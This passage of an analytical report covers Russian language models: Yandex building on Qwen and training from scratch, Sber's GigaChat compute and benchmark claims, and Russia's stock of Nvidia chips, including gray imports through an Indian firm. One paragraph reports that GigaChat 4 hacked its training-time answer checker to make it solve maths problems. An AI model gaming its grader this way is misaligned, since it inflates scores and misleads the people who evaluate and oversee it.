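That model was Alice AI LLM, which Yandex launched in October 2025 as the basis of a new chat assistant. Yandex's press release, *Alice, what's new?* (2025), presents it as one of a new family of Yandex models and does not mention Qwen. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the engineers' technical report on a later model, says that Yandex started Alice AI LLM from the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B and trained it further on several trillion tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. The Qwen model has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

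Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Gamayun Technical report* (2025), a paper on a small Russian-language model. Training the 235-billion-parameter version on that many tokens takes about 4.8×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Sber's pretraining target for GigaChat 4. If "several trillion" tokens means four trillion, Yandex added about 5×10^23 FLOP, a ninth of what Alibaba had already used.

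### How continued pretraining works

A developer who continues pretraining an existing model starts with one that already handles grammar, code, mathematics and general knowledge well, and usually some Russian. The new text is mainly needed to improve the model's Russian and add facts about Russian law, schools, literature and daily life.

The main danger is forgetting, because each adjustment that improves the model's Russian can make it slightly worse at something else, and these losses add up over billions of tokens. Developers limit them by adjusting the parameters in smaller steps and by mixing in text similar to the original training data.

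T-Bank, a large online bank formerly called Tinkoff, worked this way on T-pro 1.0, released in late 2024 and built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The model card, *T-pro-it-1.0*, describes a first stage of training on 100 billion tokens of Russian web pages, books, code and the bank's own data, mixed with English text to prevent forgetting. That is about 0.6% of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen 2.5. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 2×10^22 FLOP, which six H100s could supply in 100 days.

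A developer adapting a foreign model to Russian may also want to change the tokenizer. According to immers.cloud, 32,000 YandexGPT tokens hold as much Russian text as 48,000 Qwen 2.5 tokens. A model with Qwen's tokenizer therefore has to process 50% more tokens for the same Russian document, and its context window fills sooner.

Replacing the tokenizer takes some care because the model has learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and a new token has none. Developers usually keep most of the old vocabulary and replace tokens that Russian users rarely need with common Russian words and word parts. They can start each new token's embedding at the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that made up the same text. Further training then corrects these estimates. T-Bank built its next model, T-pro 2.0, on Qwen 3 and gave it a vocabulary with more Cyrillic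 tokens.

T-Bank has said that building on existing models costs up to 90% less than training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The figure is plausible, since the saving in pretraining compute was about 89% for Alice AI LLM, assuming four trillion tokens, and over 99% for the first stage of T-pro 1.0. But a developer still has to pay for engineers, data, later training stages and the chips that serve customers, so the saving on a whole project is smaller.

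A model adapted from one of Alibaba's can be very useful to a Russian bank or school, but it doesn't show that its developer could train a frontier model. Most of its general ability comes from the compute Alibaba used to train the original. Its size and design are also largely fixed, since changing either means retraining much of the model. The developer can improve it further with reinforcement learning, but this may take a very large training run, which would require the chips the developer saved by starting from Alibaba's model.

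Continued pretraining also avoids some of the hardest engineering, such as building a corpus of many trillions of tokens, choosing settings for a model that starts from random values, and keeping it stable for months. Yandex found this work much harder when it went back to training from scratch.

### Yandex's return to training from scratch

In September 2026 Yandex made publicly available two models that it said it had trained from scratch. One of them, the compact Alice AI Search Pretrain, came out on 11 September. A further-trained version writes the AI answers in Yandex's search engine, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). The model combines a mixture of experts with an encoder, which reads and selects information, and a decoder, which writes the answer.

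Ten days later Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, which has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes it as an experiment toward a single reasoning model that will power Alice's ability to carry out tasks. The project took about six months.

General pretraining used 17.5 trillion tokens. The team then trained the model on 290 billion tokens to lengthen its context window, and on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and examples of AI agents using tools. Because the model has so few active parameters, this training takes only about 3×10^23 FLOP, which fewer than 100 H100s could supply in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is often lower for models with so many small experts, but even at 20%, 200 chips would be enough.

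Much of the work went into data. Methods of rewriting and expanding text that had helped in short continued-pretraining runs needed substantial changes before they helped in full pretraining. The team doubled the amount of factual web text and applied the rewriting to the whole corpus instead of a few sources.

The team trained four versions from scratch, on 2 trillion tokens each, to measure what each change contributed. The new data raised the average test score from 63.0 to 67.0, changes to the design raised it to 68.6, and better training settings raised it to 69.1. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from the data, which no Chinese laboratory had supplied ready-made. The four runs used 8 trillion tokens in total, almost half as many as the final model.

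The team also had trouble keeping training stable. It had used small models to predict the best learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. In a preliminary run at that rate, the outputs of the expert blocks grew rapidly and the model's prediction error rose sharply, which had not happened in the smaller models. Changing how the router chose experts did not fix the problem, and adding gates to restrain the signal slowed training by about 5%.

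The team settled on a penalty added to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a token whose expert layer produces the outputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, it is proportional to

(log(exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)))²

The expression inside the outer brackets is close to the largest output, so the penalty mainly limits the few outputs that are growing too large. The penalty stopped the failures without slowing training or lowering test scores. Laboratories that train much larger models must repeatedly solve problems like this, and a failed run costs them far more.

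### How independent is the new model?

Yandex told the newspaper *Izvestia* that it had used no foreign third-party components, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). The claim is probably true of the weights but is not true of the design, and the team does not make it in its own report.

Yandex used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as its baseline. The finished model still matches a sister model, which Alibaba describes in *Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base*, in total parameters (80 billion), active parameters (3 billion), number of layers (48) and layer width. Yandex replaced Alibaba's linear attention layers, which use Gated DeltaNet, with the variant that Moonshot AI developed for Kimi Linear. Moonshot's variant can discard different parts of its summary of earlier text at different rates. In Yandex's experiments with smaller models, the change raised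 mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 points. Yandex took its method of spreading work evenly among the model's experts from DeepSeek.

As with GigaChat 3 and DeepSeek V3, a similar architecture is not evidence of copied weights. Yandex published only the final checkpoint, so outsiders cannot follow the model's training as they can with GigaChat 4. But Yandex's engineers describe failed experiments in detail and admit in the same report that the previous model began from Qwen, which makes the claim about this one more believable.

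In Yandex's own comparison, the new model scored higher than Alice AI LLM on 16 of 20 tests, with a third of the parameters. It scored lower on the other four, including TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge in English, where it got 79.0% against the older model's 84.0%. That gap may come from Alibaba's training of the older model, although larger models also tend to retain more facts.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Tokens trained by the developer | Starting weights | Developer's pretraining compute |
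|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion (all) | 1.7 terabytes of text | Random | About 6×10^23 FLOP |
| T-pro 1.0 | Late 2024 | 32 billion (all) | 100 billion in the first stage | Qwen 2.5 | About 2×10^22 FLOP in the first stage |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion (all) | 15.3 trillion | Random | About 7×10^23 FLOP |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Several trillion | Qwen3-235B-A22B | About 5×10^23 FLOP, if four trillion tokens |
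| Alice AI Foundation | September 2026 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 18.1 trillion | Random | About 3×10^23 FLOP |

Yandex's four runs in the table each used between 3×10^23 and 7×10^23 FLOP, with no growth in four years. GigaChat 4's pretraining target is at least seven times as large as any of them. This does not prove that Yandex couldn't do more. Its closed models may have used more compute, and training methods now get far more out of each operation than they did in 2022. Yandex also needs chips to serve its users, and it has not disclosed what the new model cost.

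### Thrift or dependence?

Starting from Qwen was an efficient choice for a company short of chips. Pretraining a model like Qwen3-235B-A22B from scratch would occupy nearly 1,400 H100s for 100 days. Yandex's additional training would have needed about 150 over the same period, leaving the rest for experiments or customers. Adapting open models is also common in Russian business. Maxim Bolotskikh, an industry expert quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), argued that it is often cheaper, faster and more effective for practical problems, though he added that it takes AI skills that not all large companies have.

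The Russia Program argues instead that Russia has replaced its dependence on American technology with dependence on Chinese technology, and that each product built on a Chinese model makes it harder to switch later. This describes T-Bank fairly well, since it moved from one generation of Qwen to the next. But The Russia Program goes too far when it writes that Russian companies cannot train large language models from scratch. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite and Alice AI Foundation from scratch, and Sber very probably did the same on a larger scale with GigaChat.

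Dependence on open weights also differs from dependence on a cloud service or chip supplier, because Alibaba cannot switch off a model that Yandex has already downloaded. It can, however, stop publishing new models or publish less useful versions. Alibaba released base models, which are generally easier to adapt, for the smaller members of the Qwen3 family but not for the 235-billion-parameter one, so the version that Yandex names as its starting point is one that Alibaba had already turned into a chatbot. Alibaba has also kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that generation, closed.

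Chinese laboratories dominate the supply of open-weight models, but Russian developers have other sources. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten main open-weight releases from January and February 2026, eight of which were Chinese. One Russian developer has adapted a model from the French company Mistral, and Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio* offers customers open models from OpenAI and Google, as well as the Qwen3 model on which Yandex built Alice AI LLM.

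Russian policy may push companies towards training their own models. Products on the state's register of domestic software get an advantage in public procurement, and for years the register placed no limits on foreign open-source code. Separate criteria for AI software came into force in March 2026. A model with no foreign weights should be easier to defend as Russian, though Yandex has not said that this was why it returned to training from scratch.

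If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing strong models, T-Bank would be affected first, because it has shown no sign that it can pretrain a large model itself. Yandex could continue with small models, but it would need many more chips or another foreign model to replace Qwen at the size of Alice AI LLM. Sber pretrains its own large models, so it would mainly lose access to the Chinese laboratories' published research.

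## How far behind the frontier are Russia's best models?

GigaChat 4 had the largest pretraining run that any Russian company has disclosed, so it is the best model to compare with the frontier. It is about four years behind the leading American models in training compute, but only about a year behind on some well-known tests. Sber ran nearly all of those tests itself, and the gap is wide on some harder tests.

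### Training compute

GigaChat 4 has 41 billion active parameters and a pretraining target of 20 trillion tokens, so the compute rule gives

6 × (4.1×10^10) × (2×10^13) ≈ 4.9×10^24 FLOP

This is about a hundredth of the compute of the run used for comparison. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 28 billion active parameters and a target of about 11 trillion training tokens, which works out to 1.8×10^24 FLOP. Both figures assume that Sber reached its targets.

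The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. GigaChat 4's pretraining used half that much. The act also counts later training and synthetic data generation, which would bring the model somewhat closer to the threshold. Synthetic data alone would not make up the difference. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model the size of DeepSeek V3 could have generated GigaChat 3's 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens with about 4×10^23 FLOP.

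Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. One of them is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Based on the hardware and length of training, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1×10^25 FLOP, more than four times GigaChat 4's figure and eleven times GigaChat 3.5's. The estimate is rough, but even half that amount would be more than either GigaChat model used.

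| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GigaChat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 4.3 |
| GLM-4 (Z.ai, China) | January 2024 | 1.2×10^25 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 7.7 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 93 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | About 100 |
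| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 | 2.0 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 1.8×10^24 | 0.4 |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 4.9×10^24 | 1 |

The largest training runs passed GigaChat 4's level sometime between PaLM and GPT-4, which puts Sber 3 years 8 months to 4 years 7 months behind the frontier. Chinese developers passed that level by January 2024, almost three years before Sber reached it.

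The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 3, which used 93 times as much compute as GigaChat 4, compared with 100 times for Grok 4. The list stops before Grok 4, so it would not include any larger runs since then. If the largest runs have grown to nearly ten times the size of Grok 4's, as the past trend would suggest, they use over 900 times as much compute as GigaChat 4. However, Grok 4's total includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, while the GigaChat 4 figure covers only pretraining. If later training doubled GigaChat 4's total, Grok 4 would have used about 50 times as much.

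The gap with the best open Chinese models is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7×10^24 FLOP, only twice as much as GigaChat 4.

Sber does not seem to be catching up with the American laboratories. GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, released a year before GigaChat 4, would have taken 2.4×10^24 to 4.3×10^24 FLOP to pretrain if it was trained on 11 to 20 trillion tokens. On those figures, the pretraining compute of Sber's largest model grew by a factor of 1.1 to 2.1 in a year, compared with fivefold growth at the frontier.

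### Test scores

Sber's technical report includes two widely used tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and checking the results. In one of them, SWE-benchVerified, the model has to fix 500 real faults in open-source Python programs, and each fix must pass the project's own tests. GigaChat 4 fixed 80.89% of the faults, according to Antipov.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 tasks that they must complete through a command line. GigaChat 4 scored 71.26%, ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 (61.80%), about level with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (71.67%), and behind the French model Mistral Large 4 (77.78%). With so few tasks, luck alone can move a score by several points.

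GigaChat 4 did much worse on two other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects, it answered 23.91% correctly, against 43.42% for DeepSeek 4.1. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, Faisal reports that it scored 35.40% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.34%. Flash is DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line, and its V4 version has 284 billion parameters, 40% of GigaChat 4's total.

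GigaChat 4's results differ on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, though both test programming. DeepSWE is probably the better guide to how the model performs on unfamiliar work. SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, and its problems and solutions are on the public web, where they can easily end up in training data. Developers have also had two years to train models on similar tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after finding faulty test cases and signs that models had seen the solutions.

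*Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (Псковское агентство информации, 2026), based on a Sber press release, lists among the model's feats that it hacked the system that checked its answers during training and got that system to solve mathematics problems for it. This is another reason for caution, because a model that has learned such tricks can score above its real ability on any test that a program grades, unless someone reads through its work.

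The press release compares GigaChat 4 only with open-weight models, and Faisal notes that Sber left out the strongest of those, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. The leading closed models are much further ahead. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, about three times GigaChat 4's score. Anthropic let its model use tools, which can raise scores considerably. In Moonshot AI's November 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9% on the same exam without tools and 44.9% with them. If Sber tested without tools, part of the gap comes from the test conditions, but DeepSeek's result under Sber's own method shows that GigaChat 4 is weak on this exam regardless.

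### Why GigaChat 3.5 has two sets of scores

In July 2026, Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* listed 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.48% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In November, Sber's report on GigaChat 4 listed 64.70% and 30.30% for the same model.

The most likely reason is that Sber had released a second version in between. The July model answered immediately, while GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, released on 10 September, works through a problem before answering. Sber reported that the score rose from 56 to 85 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 44 to 77 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions (Dexter, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, 2026). Sber probably used this version for the November comparison.

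That may not be the whole explanation. GigaChat 4 scores 80.82% on SWE-bench Verified in its instant mode and 80.89% in its reasoning mode, a difference of less than one problem out of 500. Reasoning before each answer adds little to GigaChat 4's score on that test, perhaps because an agent already works in many small steps. The September model's extra training may have mattered more than its reasoning, or Sber may have changed its test set-up.

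Sber changed something on at least one other test, Natural Plan, which involves planning trips and meetings. The July card lists a score of 27.14 for the instant model. In September, Sber reported 64 for the version without reasoning.

Scores on agent tests depend heavily on the set-up, because a model works through a separate program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. For SWE-bench in July, Sber used a simple program called mini-swe-agent and allowed 250 steps. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 44.8% under those conditions, while DeepSeek had reported 73.1% with its own set-up and with reasoning switched on. The two November figures are a better comparison of GigaChat 4 with its predecessor, because the rise from 42.6% to 80.89% reflects both progress in the model and changes in how Sber tested it.

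### Outside evidence and Russian-language tests

No independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 when Faisal wrote about it two days after its release. Earlier GigaChat models had received some outside attention, little of it favorable. In *Import AI 417* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected the small open GigaChat models of 2025 to struggle against their many free competitors.

Professors at Skoltech, a technical university, wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions in nine areas of computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9% of them correctly. An examining board in Moscow gave it a 4, or "good", in the qualifying exam for master's graduates, according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026). Using new questions makes the test more reliable, because the model can't have seen the answers. But without scores for foreign models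 on the same questions, the result doesn't measure how far GigaChat is behind the frontier.

The main Russian-language comparison is MERA, a set of tests run by an industry alliance whose founders include Sber and Yandex. It includes questions from the national school-leaving exam, quiz-game questions, arithmetic and programming. Sber submitted its own results for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, and MERA lists the settings Sber used. Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra reports MERA text scores of 67.3 for that model, 71.2 for the larger 3.1 Ultra and 61.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

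Both GigaChat models beat a strong Chinese model in Russian but trail it on several English tests. The same pattern holds for GigaChat 4. In Sber's comparison of Russian dialogue, it scored 86, against 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for GLM-5.3. A Russian customer who mostly needs letters, summaries and answers in Russian may find it as good as any Chinese model. This advantage probably comes from Sber's choice of training text and tuning for Russian users, and it doesn't require a large training run.

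### The lag in months

One way to estimate the lag from benchmark scores is to find when other developers first reported the same level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, almost exactly a year before Sber presented GigaChat 4.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Early American model at this level | Lag | Early Chinese model at this level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
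| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (80.9%) | 12 months | MiniMax M2.5, February 2026 (80.2%) | 9 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (77.3%) | 10 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | Grok 4, July 2025 (about 25%) | 16 months | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (23.9%) | 13 months |

The figures for Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking are for tests without tools. If Sber allowed tools, the lag on that exam is longer, because OpenAI's Deep Research, which can search the web, scored 26.6% in February 2025. All the figures come from the developers, who used different set-ups, so a difference of a month or two in the lag means little.

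The table may understate the lag because it leaves out DeepSWE, where GigaChat 4 scored less than half what DeepSeek did. Sber also chose which tests to publish.

For the Chinese models, Epoch AI provides a broader measure that combines many tests into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is set at 150. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, of May 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, of June 2026, each score about 153, with lower error bounds of roughly 151 and 149. The Chinese laboratories thus took at most nine or ten months to catch up with GPT-5. GigaChat 4 is behind the best Chinese models on the hardest tests, so its overall lag behind the American frontier is probably longer than theirs. A reasonable estimate is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American models and between a few months and a year behind the leading Chinese ones. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap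 is a little greater.

### Why the lag in capability is shorter than the lag in compute

A model trained with a hundredth of the compute is not a hundredth as good, because the returns to compute diminish. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to

(training compute)^(−0.05)

A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, so it removes only about a fifth of the error. Later studies found different exponents, but all of them found diminishing returns. A reduction of that size can still determine whether a model finishes a long task.

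Better methods explain why GigaChat 4 can far outperform GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace it halves six times in four years, so a run of 4.9×10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what would have taken about 3×10^26 FLOP with the methods of late 2022.

But xAI and OpenAI have the new methods too. If GigaChat 4 is about a year behind, it has benefited from one extra year of progress, which at the same pace would cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 2.8. Grok 4 used 100 times as much compute as GigaChat 4 and came out only 16 months earlier. Diminishing returns explain part of the difference, and Sber also had help from other sources.

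Published Chinese designs are one of them. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, and it has checked this method on models whose true figures it knows. It estimated 4.6×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0×10^24, so the model scored as well as a typical model with nearly five times the compute. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about twice the true figure. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case is strong evidence alone, but the results fit DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. Sber gets some of that efficiency by borrowing DeepSeek's designs.

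Training after pretraining can also raise test scores with little compute. Sber made GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning by having the model solve mathematics and programming problems in several ways, then training it further on the attempts that an automatic checker marked as successful, according to Dexter. This raised its LiveCodeBench score by 29 points. Generating even a trillion tokens of attempts would take only about 5.6×10^22 FLOP, some 3% of the model's pretraining compute, although chips usually work less efficiently when generating text.

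Synthetic text probably helped earlier, during pretraining. Sber's July card compares base models, before any tuning for chat. GigaChat 3.5 beats the base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on average in general knowledge and reasoning (72.3 against 71.9), mathematics (78.1 against 75.2) and programming (71.9 against 67.1). It is far ahead on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises from 2021 (80.49 against 66.46), but behind on a newer collection drawn from LiveCodeBench (54.31 against 57.25) and slightly behind on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. A model would show this pattern if it had been trained on millions of synthetic exercises resembling the older tests but had learned fewer facts about the world. The scores are not enough to confirm this, and DeepSeek may simply have put less effort into those older tests.

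Stronger foreign models may have written some of that text, though Sber has not named its sources. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, passes on skills at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation would fit the scores fairly well, since it works best for well-defined skills such as solving equations or fixing code. The broad knowledge that Humanity's Last Exam tests is harder to copy.

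All of these shortcuts, such as following a published design or learning from a stronger model's answers, depend on experiments that another laboratory has already paid for. They help explain how Sber, with 1% of the compute, can stay within a year or so of the leaders on some tests, but they would be much less useful to a developer trying to overtake the leaders.

### Sber's claims of parity

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, has said that GigaChat 2 MAX rivals "ChatGPT 4.0" and that GigaChat Ultra Preview matches "ChatGPT 5.0", according to a summary of his remarks, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*.

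The claim about GigaChat 2 MAX is close to the truth. If Vedyakhin meant GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, Sber's model was a little weaker on at least one Russian-language test, a set of 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 76.6% and GigaChat 2 MAX 70.2%, according to Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500*. The scores probably come from T-Bank, which competes with Sber but had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI. GPT-4o was no longer a demanding standard by December 2025, when the comparison was made. On the same problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.2% and T-Bank's own T-pro 2.0 scored 94%.

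Sber's own figures contradict the claim about GPT-5. The July card includes three comparisons in which a judge chooses between a GigaChat answer and one from GPT-5. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra came out four months after the preview and should have been at least as good. It scored about 38 out of 100 in the two Russian-language arenas, where 50 would mean parity, and 55.5 in the third comparison. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 8.6%, while OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 the previous August. Differences in set-up and reasoning cannot explain a gap that large.

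GigaChat 3.5 Ultra passed GPT-5 in those arenas in July 2026, scoring 69.5 and 62.9 in the two Russian ones. DeepSeek V3.2 scored almost the same, with 69.3 and 63.6. Judges in such comparisons tend to reward long, well-organised answers, and a model can learn to write those without getting better at difficult work. That month, the instant version of GigaChat 3.5 still scored far below GPT-5's reported result on SWE-bench Verified.

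Sber's later claims are narrower but still go too far. In September it presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning as the only open Russian model with a reasoning mode, according to Vedomosti. T-Bank had already released one. *T-pro 2.0* describes an open-weight Russian model that can answer directly or reason first, though it started from Alibaba's weights. In November Sber's press release said that GigaChat 4 competes on equal terms with the leading open models in every area it tested, from programming to Russian dialogue. This claim is fair for Russian dialogue and for following instructions, where Sber's composite score of 87 ties with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But it is hard to reconcile with GigaChat 4's DeepSWE score, which is less than half of the DeepSeek model's.

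In the same remarks, Vedyakhin acknowledged that Western sanctions limit Russia's computing capacity and widen its gap with the United States and China.

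## How many AI chips does Russia have, and how do more get in?

Sber and Yandex do not disclose how many AI chips they own, so estimates rely on insiders' remarks and customs records. These suggest that Russia had between 10,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, most likely about 20,000. The yardstick run would need about 145,000 for 100 days.

Since 2022, nearly all new Nvidia chips in Russia have been gray imports. Traders have brought in thousands of chips this way in a single year, but they are much less likely to manage 100,000.

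### Supercomputers from before the invasion

Before 2022, Russian companies bought Nvidia chips openly and entered their largest machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. The November 2021 edition included two from Sber and three from Yandex.

| Machine | Owner | First listed | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | 1,200 V100s | About 150 |
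| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | 792 A100s | About 250 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,592 A100s | About 500 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 A100s | About 340 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2021 | 1,096 A100s | About 350 |

The five machines have 5,768 chips, but these are equivalent to only about 1,600 H100s, because an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100 and a V100 about an eighth. The machines were enough to train the models of 2022 and 2023, such as Yandex's YaLM-100B and Sber's ruGPT-3.5. But Sber's two machines would have taken about a year of uninterrupted use to pretrain GigaChat 4, and they don't support the FP8 arithmetic that Sber used for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

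### Sber's 9,000 chips

*As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) cites an anonymous expert with inside knowledge of Sber who said the company had gathered around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. This is the best-known figure for Sber's later purchases, but Dobrynin's employer, the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, could not confirm it.

The article also does not say which models of GPU (graphics processing unit) Sber had, and the term covers everything from gaming cards to H100s. If all 9,000 were A100s, they were equivalent to fewer than 3,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware describes Sber's equipment as a mixture of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian-made hardware, which makes it less likely that Sber had the equivalent of 9,000 H100s.

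In March 2025, www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) put the number of GPUs in data centres across Russia at only about 10,000, with the A100 and H100 the most popular models for AI. Managers at the telecoms companies Rostelecom and MTS thought the country would need 70,000 by 2030.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. Sber's 9,000 and the 5,768 older chips already add up to nearly 15,000, without counting any chips that Yandex or the cloud companies bought after the invasion. Perhaps the 10,000 covered only commercial data centres, or Sber had retired its oldest machine, or the expert's number was too high.

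Trade records are better evidence, and they show that one Indian company, Shreya Life Sciences, sent Russia nearly 8,000 H100s in five months of 2024. A national stock of about 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 is therefore credible even if the expert was wrong about Sber. Some of Shreya's chips may be among Sber's 9,000, so adding the two numbers could count some chips twice.

### An estimate for late 2026

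Russia has certainly received more chips since then, including newer models. Selectel, a large Russian cloud company, began offering Nvidia's H200 and RTX 6000 Pro in 2025 or 2026, and both were released after Nvidia left the country. No good public count exists for 2026, but two growth rates allow a rough estimate.

To go from 10,000 GPUs in early 2025 to 70,000 in five years, Russia's stock would have to grow by almost 50% a year. At that pace, Russia would have about 20,000 by the end of 2026. But the Rostelecom and MTS managers were describing what the market needed, and imports may have grown more slowly.

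The other rate is Shreya's, about 1,600 H100s a month. At that rate, other suppliers would have delivered a little over 50,000 from April 2024 to November 2026. No published trade data shows imports that large, so 50,000 is closer to a ceiling than to a likely figure. The lower end of the range, about 10,000, assumes that Russia has little more than Shreya's H100s and the five older supercomputers.

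At 40% utilisation, 9,000 H100s deliver

9,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1×10^23 FLOP per day

GigaChat 4's pretraining target of 4.9×10^24 FLOP would take them about 16 days, and the yardstick run more than four years.

| Chips used | GigaChat 4's pretraining | Yardstick run |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 A100s | 50 days | 14 years |
| 9,000 H100s | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 7 days | 2 years |
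| 50,000 H100s | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 145,000 H100s | 1 day | 100 days |

Even if Russia had 50,000 H100-equivalents, a frontier-scale training run would occupy all of them for more than nine months, about the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Sber, Yandex, the cloud companies and the state keep their chips in different places and need many of them to serve users. Sber could probably spare a few thousand for one run. That is more than enough to train another model like GigaChat 4, which would take about 1,400 H100s for 100 days.

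### A small share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If Russia has 20,000, its share is about one in 800. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million, nearly 190 times what Sber would have if all of its roughly 9,000 reported GPUs were H100s. OpenAI had about 400,000 a year earlier, so during 2025 it added an average of 9,000 H100-equivalents about every two and a half days.

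Russia is also behind much smaller countries. According to State of AI's *COMPUTE INDEX*, the Swiss research supercomputer Alps has 10,752 H100-generation chips, and JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has 23,536. Each is a single connected system, whereas Sber's chips may be spread over several sites.

Russian planners had hoped for many more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Together they would have about as many chips as the yardstick run needs. According to the March 2025 count, Russian data centres had just enough GPUs in total for one of these supercomputers.

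### The Indian servers

The largest documented shipment of AI chips to Russia went through Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. The company had close ties to Russia, having started in Moscow in 1995. Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024) reports that it began shipping technology in September 2022, at first to companies that the United States later sanctioned.

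*How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2024) used two commercial trade databases to show that Shreya exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Each holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD. The records listed H100s for 998 of the servers, which makes 7,984 chips. If the rest were similar, the total was almost 8,900.

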